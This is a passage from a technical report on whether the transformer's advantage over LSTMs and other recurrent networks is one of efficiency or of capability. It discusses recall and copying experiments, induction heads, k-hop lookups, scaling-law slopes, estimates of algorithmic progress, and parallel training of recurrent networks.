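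This difference is in what the models learned rather than in how fully they used the chip. Kaplan and colleagues compared networks by their number of weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Both kinds of network use each of these weights about once per token, so networks of equal size do roughly equal arithmetic on each token. The transformer also compares queries with keys, but this adds little arithmetic on texts of this length unless the model is very small. The result is also consistent with RNMT+ matching the transformer in translation, where the sentences were short and the LSTM had attention to the source text.

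Larger transformers also made better use of long texts. Within each model, the loss fell roughly as a power of a token's position in the 1,024-token text, and it fell more steeply in larger models. If the LSTMs had no such improvement, the gap between the two architectures would widen with size. But Kaplan and colleagues gave the comparison only a short paragraph and didn't describe how they tuned the LSTMs. Two years earlier, Chen and colleagues had shown that better training techniques could close most of a gap that seemed to come from the architecture.

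The first GPT model is weaker evidence, although it is often cited for the same point. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer on thousands of unpublished books and then adapted it to a range of language tasks. When they replaced the transformer with an LSTM, the average score on eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1. The LSTM did better on only one task, recognising paraphrases.

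However, the LSTM had one layer, while the transformer had twelve. By a rough count, the LSTM had less than half as many weights, not counting the vocabulary embeddings. The largest drop, from 45.4 to 30.3, was on judging whether a single sentence is grammatical. The LSTM's small size may well explain this drop. A lack of long-range memory can't, because such sentences are far shorter than the 200 or so tokens that an LSTM can use.

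### Tests of copying and recall

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model remembers a word or guesses it from the topic. A model copying a random string can't guess this way. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model from 2023, on this task, with about 160 million weights each. They also trained an LSTM with 40 million weights, the largest they managed to train. Mamba is a useful control because it can train on all positions of a text at once, as the transformer can, but has a fixed-size state instead of direct access to earlier tokens.

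On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers learned to copy from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. The LSTM did not learn the task, although it could learn to copy shorter strings. A string of 300 random letters carries only about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits each. The LSTM's state was larger than that, so its failure was a failure of training, which the counting argument does not explain.

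In another test, the networks trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly, then had to copy strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than those in training. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded the letters' positions. One version, with an encoding that Jelassi and colleagues designed for copying, was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. The transformers' success on long strings therefore evidently depends on the position encoding as well as on attention.

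The same team then had the networks find a short run of letters in a longer string and write the letters that followed it. When the run came after the string, the networks had to store the whole string, because any part of it might be needed. The transformers did well on strings longer than those in training, and the recurrent models did poorly. When the run came first, the recurrent models handled longer strings perfectly and beat some of the transformers. They could keep the run in their state until it appeared in the string and discard everything else. Recurrent networks therefore have difficulty with long inputs when the part they will need can't be known in advance, but not with long inputs in general.

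To find out whether this affects language models, Jelassi and colleagues compared existing Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. The Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity at each size. But a transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at retrieving a phone number from a list of names and numbers once the list had 70 or more entries. The smallest transformer also beat the largest Mamba at copying passages of ordinary text. When the words of a passage were shuffled, which makes it harder to compress, the largest Mamba could not copy any 300-token passage correctly.

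Seventy phone numbers of ten digits carry about 2,300 bits, and Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to store the passages they failed to copy. As with the LSTM, the state had room in practice, but something about the architecture or its training kept the model from filling it with the right information. A compute-equivalent gain based on perplexity would have put Mamba slightly ahead, so perplexity, the usual measure in estimates of algorithmic progress, can fail to reflect a large difference in what two models can do.

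*Zoology* (2023) measured how much this kind of recall matters in ordinary text by comparing 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, which combine each token with earlier ones mainly according to how far back they are. The best convolutional models were up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than the attention models, and 82 per cent of the gap came from weaker recall of things that had already appeared in the text. If a story introduces a Captain Ferreira, for example, a model with good recall will give "Ferreira" a high probability the next time it reads "Captain". At this kind of recall, an attention model with 70 million weights beat a convolutional one with 1.4 billion.

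Gated convolutions are not LSTMs, so these figures don't measure the gap the transformer opened in 2017. They do help explain the pattern in the results of Kaplan and colleagues. Later in a text, more of the names and phrases have already appeared, so recall helps predict the next token more often.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Transformers carry out this kind of recall with induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2021. An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If the text contains "Captain Ferreira" and the current token is "Captain", it raises the probability of "Ferreira". This takes two attention heads in successive layers:

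- In the earlier layer, a head at each position copies information about the token just before it. The position of "Ferreira" now carries a record that "Captain" came before it.
- In the later layer, the current "Captain" sends out a query for positions with that record. The query matches the key at "Ferreira", and the head copies the value there into its output.

The copying method in *Repeat After Me* is the same operation with longer runs of tokens. Jelassi and colleagues tested whether their trained transformers used it by putting duplicate runs of letters in the strings. Accuracy held steady when the duplicates were up to four letters long and fell when they were five or longer, which would be expected if the network finds its place by matching about five letters at a time.

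Induction heads are a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from its input without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short phase of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. They also found heads that match passages with similar meanings instead of identical tokens. Such a head could continue a list of English words and their French translations, the sort of few-shot task GPT-3 became known for. The team showed that removing the heads damaged in-context learning in small models, but for large models the evidence was mostly that the heads and in-context learning appeared together.

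Recurrent networks can learn in context too. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols. Some chains used the last symbol and others the last three. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the network had to infer both the type of chain and its probabilities from the sequence. The LSTMs could do this, but they had to be much larger than the transformers to do it reliably.

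A network can do this task without remembering the whole sequence, by keeping a running count of how often each symbol has followed each combination of earlier ones. With three symbols, that means 9 counts for the simpler chains and 81 for the others, however long the sequence is. A state of fixed size is therefore enough, which fits Deora and colleagues' finding that larger LSTMs succeeded. By this report's definitions, the transformer's advantage here is a gain in efficiency.

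Other comparisons had similar results. Park and colleagues, in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), found that Mamba did about as well as transformers at inferring a numerical rule from examples in the prompt, but worse on tasks that required retrieving particular items. Akyürek and colleagues tested whether models could learn artificial languages from the prompt. According to Jelassi and colleagues, that study traced the transformers' advantage to heads that match runs of tokens. Recurrent networks can therefore learn in context too. They do it well when a compact summary of the examples is enough, but poorly when the answer depends on the exact content of one example.

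### Lookups in several steps

Some questions require several lookups in a row. In their talk slides, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Hsu, Sanford and Telgarsky give the example of a text that states several people's professions and then who their mothers are. To give the profession of John's mother, a model must first find that his mother is Helen and then that Helen is a doctor. The formal version of this task is called k-hop induction heads, where k is the number of lookups.

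Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, define the k-hop task on strings such as "baebcabebdea". For one hop, the model finds the previous occurrence of the last letter, "a", and returns the letter after it, "b". For two hops, it finds the previous occurrence of that "b" and returns the letter after it, "c". Each hop starts from the result of the one before, so the task appears to need k sequential steps.

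A transformer can follow k hops in about log₂ k steps by working on all positions at once. Early layers give every position a pointer to the place where its first hop lands. In the next layer, each position copies the pointer stored at that place, which gives it a pointer two hops ahead. The layer after that extends the reach to four hops, and the next to eight. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, with vectors whose width does not grow with the length of the text or with k.

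Trained transformers came close to this theoretical result. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers, with up to 5 million weights, on strings of 100 symbols and up to 16 hops. Transformers with four layers handled up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16, as the formula predicts. Their attention patterns also resembled the pointers in the proof.

A recurrent network has difficulty with this task because it reads the text in order. Each hop leads to an earlier place in the text, so the network reads the last link of the chain first, before it has the information to determine which links it will need. In the example, it reads that Helen is a doctor before anything shows that Helen is relevant, so it has to store everyone's profession. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or a state that grows at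 least in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the text. The same bound applies to Mamba, and similar bounds apply to several forms of attention that reduce computation by comparing only some pairs of tokens or approximating the comparison.

This result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, though the claim that transformers can't do much better than logarithmic depth does. But the bound is weak for realistic numbers because k⁶ grows fast. Leaving aside constants, the minimum state size for a text of a million tokens is about 244 with 4 hops, which any LSTM exceeds, and 1 with 10 hops. The theorem shows that the two architectures differ for long enough texts, but it doesn't show that a recurrent network of ordinary size would fail on any text used for training.

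A model with too few layers can also compensate by writing down intermediate results. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer needs about k written steps to do k hops, unless it is very wide. A reasoning model uses this method when it writes "John's mother is Helen" before looking for Helen's profession. The saving from k steps to log₂ k therefore matters most when the model must answer immediately.

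### Larger states, better training and added attention

The in-principle limits on copying and repeated lookups apply only when text length is unbounded. For any fixed length, a large enough state removes them. On a strict reading, the transformer's direct access is therefore a capability innovation only if text length has no cap. For texts of up to 1,000 tokens, or any other fixed number, it is an efficiency innovation, and the important question is how much memory and computation the larger state would need.

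An LSTM would need far more weights than a transformer to keep as large a state. The first GPT model stored 18,432 numbers per token in its keys and values, or about 9.4 million over its full context of 512 tokens. The LSTM that Radford and colleagues compared it with stored 4,096 in total, counting both the hidden state and the cell state. The number of recurrent weights in an LSTM grows with the square of its width, so a one-layer LSTM with 9.4 million numbers in its state would have about 90 trillion recurrent weights.

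An LSTM would need far fewer numbers than the transformer stores to remember 512 tokens, since each token carries less than 16 bits of information. But widening an LSTM layer tenfold to give it more memory still multiplies its recurrent weights, and its arithmetic per token, by a hundred, because both grow with the square of the width. Adding layers instead takes fewer weights and less arithmetic, but it also lengthens the path that gradients have to travel.

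Most of the failures researchers have observed happened well below these limits. The LSTM that could not learn to copy 300 letters had enough memory to store them, and so did the large Mamba models that failed to copy passages of text. These are failures of learning, and the theory doesn't rule out that a better update rule or training method would fix them. The gap is larger in practice than the counting argument can explain, which supports the capability view, but the part it can't explain might not be permanent.

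So far the most reliable remedy has been to add some attention. In *Zoology*, convolutional models with a small amount of attention, applied only at positions selected based on the input, closed 97.4 per cent of the gap. Jelassi and colleagues also recommended combining the two approaches, and some developers have done so in large models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both released in 2025, have three layers with a fixed-size state for every layer with full attention. Their designers evidently thought that most layers, but not all, could do without direct access to every token.

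These results support a capability gain from attention, but they don't show that it came from parallel training. Mamba trains on all positions at once and still has poor recall. The LSTM with a cache processes text in order, yet it can copy distant words because it can look them up in the cache. A recurrent network that could attend to all of its earlier states would still train slowly, but its memory would grow with the text as a transformer's does, so the counting argument would no longer apply to it.

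Even the k-hop task, which Sanford and colleagues present as evidence for the importance of parallelism, fits this account. A recurrent network with attention could store at each position the answers for one hop, two hops and so on up to k. When it reaches a new token, it looks up the position where the first hop lands. The one-hop answer stored there is the new token's two-hop answer, the two-hop answer is its three-hop answer, and so on. This takes one lookup per position, however large k is, whereas a transformer needs more layers as k grows. Recurrent networks without attention are weak on this task because their memory is small, not because they have to read in order.

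## The case that the gain depends on scale

The transformer may have saved a modest amount of compute in small training runs and an enormous amount in large ones. If so, its advantage over the LSTM can't be expressed as a single number. The evidence comes from experiments on how fast each network's loss falls as training compute grows.

### A gain that changes with compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the old method's compute to the new one's at the same loss. It is usually given as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of the old method's compute. If an LSTM trained with compute C reaches some loss, and a transformer reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at C. For example, if the LSTM needs 10¹⁷ FLOP and the transformer needs 10¹⁶, the gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP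 is 10.

Working out f requires a law for how loss depends on compute. Part of a language model's loss never goes away, because even a perfect model can't be certain which word comes next. This floor is called the irreducible loss. The excess above it falls roughly as a power of compute:

- LSTM: excess loss = bC^(−β)
- transformer: excess loss = aC^(−α)

The exponents α and β determine how fast the loss falls, and the coefficients a and b set its level. On a graph with logarithmic axes, each law is a straight line. The two networks have the same loss when

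a(C/f)^(−α) = bC^(−β)

Dividing by a and raising both sides to the power −1/α gives C/f = (b/a)^(−1/α) C^(β/α). Solving for f gives

f(C) = (b/a)^(1/α) C^(1 − β/α)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is constant. The lines are parallel, and the transformer saves the same factor at every scale. If α is larger than β, the lines diverge and f grows without limit. The LSTM's loss could also level off above a loss that the transformer can reach. No amount of compute would then bring the LSTM to that loss, and f would be undefined there.

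The last case is a capability innovation in the strict sense. A growing f is still an efficiency gain, because the LSTM can match the transformer with enough compute, but the compute it needs rises faster than the transformer's.

Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9 and fitted an excess loss of 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for modern transformers. With these values,

f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

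This gives a gain of about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 14 at 10¹⁷. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain. If a transformer's compute increases tenfold, a competing LSTM needs about 24 times its own compute to keep up. The two lines cross near 10¹³ FLOP. Below that tiny amount, the LSTM should be the better choice.

### Measuring the two slopes

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million weights and transformers with up to 29 million on the same collection of web pages. The LSTMs had a single layer and followed a 2017 study on getting the best results from such networks. The transformers were of two kinds, a modern one and a "retro" one that approximated the 2017 design by reversing four later improvements. For each kind of network, the team tried eight learning rates at eleven widths, then fitted a line through the lowest losses reached at each level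 of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Adding the floor gives total losses of 5.3 and 4.4, or perplexities of about 200 and 81, so all of these models were poor by current standards. The figure of 29 also seems to be partly extrapolated. An LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach an excess loss of 2.5 under the fitted law, but the largest LSTM, trained on 40 tokens per weight, used only about 10¹⁷ by the usual count of six operations per weight per token.

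The retro transformer's loss fell almost as fast as the modern one's, with an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093. Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also made little difference to the exponent. Refinements since 2017 therefore shifted the transformer's line without changing its slope much, whereas the step from LSTM to transformer did change the slope. That difference in slope is therefore less likely to be an artefact that any change to the network would produce.

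Gundlach and colleagues measured these gains per FLOP, using a profiler that counts the operations a network performs, so a chip's idle time doesn't affect the comparison. Higher utilisation therefore can't explain any part of the 7.9-fold or 29-fold gain, and its benefit is additional. If a transformer also did 1.9 times as much arithmetic per second, as it did in the comparison with RNMT+, a 29-fold saving in operations would be a 55-fold saving in chip time.

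For the same reason, parallel training across positions can't directly cause the steeper slope. The cause must be in what the network learns from each operation, which could depend on factors such as attention's access to earlier tokens or the transformer's greater depth. The experiment doesn't separate these factors.

### Extending the lines to large training runs

Extended to the amounts of compute in use in 2017, the fitted lines give a gain of about 77. Gundlach and colleagues also extended them to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for 2023, and divided the total gain into three parts:

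- a factor of 352 for replacing the LSTM with a "Kaplan-style" transformer
- a factor of 3.7 for a better balance between model size and training text
- a factor of 2.6 for other improvements, mostly mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token

Together these come to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from the LSTM accounts for 72 per cent of the total.

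"Kaplan-style" refers to a 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues, which advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. The Kaplan-style transformer is the retro transformer with its compute split between model size and training text as the 2020 study advised. Gundlach and colleagues did not train it but calculated its performance from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Without the loss from following the older advice, the gain from replacing the LSTM would be a factor of about 1,300.

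The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's, whereas C in the formula above is the LSTM's compute. A gain of 352 therefore means that an LSTM would have needed about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a Kaplan-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²². Putting 1.3 × 10²² into f(C) would instead show how small a transformer run could match an LSTM run of that size.

Epoch AI, in its article on software progress, called the study's extrapolation heroic because it went five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, since 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is more than ten million times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

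Small errors in the slopes can greatly change the total over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the study, which Epoch AI discussed, gave a total of over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. The different endpoint explains part of that change, but a total this sensitive is at best a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

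### Why other estimates are smaller

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted one scaling law to the published scores of 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent, on Wikipedia and newspaper text. They did not run a controlled experiment. In their law, transformers have the same exponents as the other models, but their loss is lower by a constant factor. In the best fit, the reduction was 4.6 per cent.

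That small difference is worth a lot of compute because the loss falls so slowly. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Ho and colleagues' median estimate is a gain of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At 10²² FLOP, the median is 6.6. The estimates are close because Ho and colleagues assumed that the exponents are the same, so this isn't evidence against a growing gain. They also tried laws in which the exponents changed over the years, and these fitted about as well.

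Their law also includes a steady yearly improvement in algorithms, which may absorb part of the transformer's gain. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, and that the advantage over LSTMs was ten times as large at 2025's scale as at 2018's. According to Byrnes, Ho and colleagues' method would record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even though the algorithms had not changed.

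Compute and time rose together in the data, so their effects are hard to separate, and Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations. A small model trained in 2023 would help separate them by showing what had improved apart from scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had a similar problem when it estimated progress directly from released models, because it had too few starting models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute to test whether the gains depended on scale.

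Ho and colleagues also did not control for text length, which matters because LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens. They estimate a 7.2-fold saving from the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues give Ho and colleagues' estimate as 60, but that figure is evidently the 61-fold saving that Ho and colleagues quote from Hernandez and Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 translation system.

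Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, classed the transformer as a "compute-dependent" innovation, one whose main benefits appear only in large training runs. They estimated that it reduced training compute by a factor of 20 to 50, based on figures in "Attention Is All You Need". The lower estimate compares the base transformer, at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for English-to-German translation, with the best earlier system, at 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The higher estimate compares the big transformer, at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, with a ConvS2S ensemble, at 1.2 × 10²¹.

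An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, which multiplies the training compute for a fairly small improvement. A single ConvS2S network took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for French, only 6.5 times as much as the big transformer, though it translated less well. ConvS2S is convolutional, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of replacing recurrence. Because the 2017 compute figures really measure chip time, some of the 20- to 50-fold difference may come from better utilisation.

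| Source | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.9 and 29 | Small networks trained on the same text |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 77 | The same lines extended to 2017 compute |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 352 | Lines extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan-style transformer |
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 230 published models, same exponents for all |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | 2017 translation results, partly against an ensemble |

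These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they refer to different amounts of compute and only Gundlach and colleagues measured the slopes separately. But the agreement between their 77 and Sanderson and colleagues' 20 to 50 only weakly supports either figure, since the second mixes in ensembles, convolutions and chip time.

### How much of the progress came from data

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. The individual improvements that researchers could test added up to far less, and Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the difference. A gain that grows with scale would account for most of it. A rival explanation is that developers trained later models on better text.

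Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. To represent each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design and a public dataset of training text. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better model designs a factor of 3.7.

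Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their experiment doesn't test the switch from LSTMs. The modest 3.7 is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that refinements since 2017 have mattered little. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think it contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, which a comparison at equal FLOP can't measure. They also think careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality material.

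Byrnes accepts that the switch to the transformer made a huge difference that grows with scale. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to perhaps a factor of ten, and he thinks better data played a large role in raising benchmark scores. But Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed texts, and he expects better training data to improve that only slightly. How much of the progress comes from data therefore depends partly on how progress is measured. For example, training on well-written explanations may help a model answer exam questions without making it much better at predicting the text of an old newspaper.

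Epoch AI's article gives weight to both scale and better data as explanations. It notes that models have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by a gain that depends on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTM and the transformer on the same text, so better data can't account for the gap they measured between the two. But better data does weaken one argument for their extrapolation, which is that its total of 3,360 comes within a factor of seven of Ho and colleagues' 22,000. If much of the 22,000 came from data, a calculation that leaves data out should fall well short of it.

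The 22,000 figure may be far too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the developers with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms, which distorts the estimated benefit of more data. His first rough correction makes the yearly rate of progress about nine times slower. Because the rate compounds, this would reduce 22,000 to about 3. Although this is an extreme case, it makes the historical total a poor check on the extrapolation, which has to be justified by the measured slopes.

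### Whether the slopes really differ

The best independent support comes from speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of recorded speech. Excess loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Halving it took 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a transformer. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to become more efficient if the trends continued in larger models.

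These LSTMs got deeper as they got wider, which made them a stronger baseline than single-layer LSTMs. By the formula above, the gain grows as C^0.15, or about 1.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, less than the 1.9-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' fit. The losses of both networks seemed to approach the same floor, which suggests that an LSTM could match a transformer's loss on this task with enough compute.

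Other studies found no difference in slope, but none made quite the same comparison. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported almost identical exponents, about 0.066, for how fast loss fell with more training text in two kinds of language model, both recurrent.

In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared a translation transformer with a hybrid that used an LSTM to write the translation. Each model had about 300 million weights and was trained on up to 512 million sentence pairs. The same scaling exponent fitted both models, so a constant factor of extra data would make up for the weaker design at any scale. But half of the hybrid was a transformer, and Bansal and colleagues say they don't know whether the result would hold for very different architectures.

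Both studies also measured how loss falls with data rather than compute. Extra compute can be used to train a larger network as well as to process more text. Suppose the excess loss is A/N^p + B/D^q, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. If compute C is divided optimally between the two, excess loss falls as 1/C^r, where r = pq/(p + q). With q at 0.28, lowering p from 0.34 to 0.2 lowers r from 0.15 to 0.12. LSTMs could therefore learn from extra text at the same rate as transformers and still improve more slowly with compute, if they benefited less from extra weights.

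Theories of scaling also disagree about whether architecture should matter. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of language models determine the scaling exponents, and that changes in architecture mostly alter the coefficients. In their account, one part of the loss falls in proportion to 1/width and another in proportion to 1/depth. Their evidence comes only from transformers.

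If their account also holds for LSTMs, the gap may come from depth. Gundlach and colleagues added a layer to their transformers for every 16 units of width but kept their LSTMs at one layer, so the part of the LSTMs' loss that depends on depth could not fall. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a shallower slope. That counts against depth as the explanation, though two layers are far fewer than the 16 in the largest transformer.

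*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect different slopes. The link between two words weakens with distance, so a model needs more training text to detect links between distant words. As the training set grows, the model can use context further back, and its loss falls. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the data exponents of small transformers from two statistics of the text alone, assuming that the network quickly learns to use whatever context the data makes usable. They expect this assumption to fail for some networks, such as shallow ones.

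An LSTM may be another exception. Khandelwal and colleagues found that LSTMs used only about the last 200 tokens, regardless of model size. Beyond some point, an LSTM would stop benefiting from the longer context that more data makes usable, while a transformer would continue to benefit. Gundlach and colleagues used texts of only 128 tokens, so their experiment can't have captured much of this effect. On longer texts, the gap could be wider than they found.

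The LSTMs may also have done worse than they could have. Training propagated gradients back only 32 steps, a quarter of the length of each text. The recurrent layer was also small. In the largest LSTM, which was 384 units wide with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it had only 1.2 million of the 20.5 million weights, and the other 19.3 million or so were for the vocabulary. About 94 per cent of the arithmetic in the forward pass therefore went into scoring every possible next token, compared with under half in the largest transformer.

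In a much wider LSTM, the recurrent layer would account for most of the arithmetic, because its number of weights grows with the square of the width. A line fitted to the small networks may not hold at that width, and its predictions could be too high or too low.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the problem of tuning. Their transformer exponent of 0.093 agrees with an earlier study that found 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokenizer and similar data, but they found very little research on how LSTMs scale. Developers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and similar effort might improve the LSTM's exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues found a transformer exponent of 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. That differs from Gundlach and colleagues' transformer result by more than twice the gap between their LSTM and transformer, so even a matched comparison may depend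 on its set-up.

The RNMT+ translation system is the hardest case to reconcile with a large and growing gain. If a training step takes three times as much arithmetic as its forward pass, RNMT+ used about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for French, over a hundred times as much as Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM. Their trend lines, extended to that scale, predict a gain of well over 100 for the transformer, but RNMT+ matched the transformer with slightly fewer operations.

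Translation is a different task, with short sentences and a source text to consult, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But RNMT+ had attention, many layers and the transformer's training techniques, while Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM had neither attention nor many layers. The growing gain they measured may therefore come largely from those two differences rather than from recurrence itself.

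## Whether recurrent networks could have been trained at the scale of GPT-3

Chips can share the work of training a recurrent network by taking different texts, layers or weights. Many people nonetheless assume that only position-parallel training made possible a run the size of GPT-3, the transformer with 175 billion weights that OpenAI trained in 2020. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the general argument that a training run may take too long to be feasible if it can't spread across enough chips, however much computing is available. Five months before the transformer appeared, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reported training models with recurrent (LSTM) layers. Shazeer and colleagues aimed to train a trillion-weight model on a trillion words of text, and they thought more hardware should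 be enough to do it.

### The largest recurrent training runs

In 2016 the largest recurrent language models ran on a few dozen chips. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained two-layer LSTMs on news sentences and lowered the best single-model perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0. Their best models were the largest that fit in a GPU's memory. That year Google built its translation system GNMT, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. It ran as 12 copies, each on eight GPUs.

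Shazeer and colleagues reached far larger sizes by putting a mixture of experts between two LSTM layers. The experts are thousands of small networks, and only about four of them process each word. The biggest model had 137 billion weights, not far short of GPT-3, though a model with 68 billion gave the best results. Nearly all of these weights were outside the recurrence, so once the first LSTM layer had finished a text, the chips could run the experts on all positions together. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that experts inside the recurrence would be more powerful, but noted that they could not then process all positions together.

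The clearest demonstration that recurrent networks could be trained quickly came from a model of product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 38 billion bytes of Amazon reviews for a month on four GPUs. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) trained the same network on three passes through the same reviews in about four hours, using 128 Nvidia V100 chips that together processed text 109 times as fast as one.

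| Run | Chips | Time | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jozefowicz and colleagues | 32 K40 | 3 weeks | 0.8 billion words, many passes | perplexity 30.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 96 K80 | 6 days | 36 million sentence pairs | 38.95 BLEU (French) |
| Shazeer and colleagues, 68 billion weights | 64 K40 | probably a few days | 100 billion words | perplexity 28.9 |
| Radford and colleagues | 4 Titan X | 1 month | 38 billion bytes | 1.12 bits per byte |
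| Puri and colleagues | 128 V100 | 4 hours | 40 gigabytes, 3 passes | 1.13 bits per character |

The results are on different texts and scales, so only the last two are comparable. By a rough count, the first and last runs each took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 5,000 times as much, at 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Engineers scaling up recurrent networks often ran into limits that had little to do with processing text sequentially. In *Language Modeling at Scale*, Patwary, Chabbi and colleagues (2018) found that the main obstacle was the table of word vectors. Each GPU had gradients for different words, and collecting them all took memory and communication in proportion to the number of GPUs. The team solved this by merging the gradients of repeated words. They could then train on about 32 times as much text with 32 times as many GPUs in only 1.25 times the time.

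### Dividing the work among chips

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has a copy of the network and processes different texts, and the copies average their gradients once per update. *Megatron-LM*, Nvidia's system for training large transformers, combines data parallelism with model parallelism, which divides the network itself. *Megatron-LM* (2019) distinguishes two forms of model parallelism. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and the second form, now usually called tensor parallelism, splits individual computations across chips.

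Pipelines suit recurrent networks well. When the first layer has processed "Snow", the second layer can start on "Snow" while the first moves on to "fell". GNMT used this method to keep eight GPUs busy on one batch. This restricted the design, because a layer that reads the text in both directions has to finish the whole text before the next layer can start. Wu and colleagues therefore used only one such layer.

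Tensor parallelism is more awkward for an LSTM. Each chip computes part of a layer's new state, and all the chips need the whole state before they can start the next position. On a text of 2,048 tokens, they have to exchange results 2,048 times in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Chips that share a transformer layer exchange results for all positions at once, a few times per layer. The total amount of data is similar, but each exchange adds a short delay.

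### How large a batch can be

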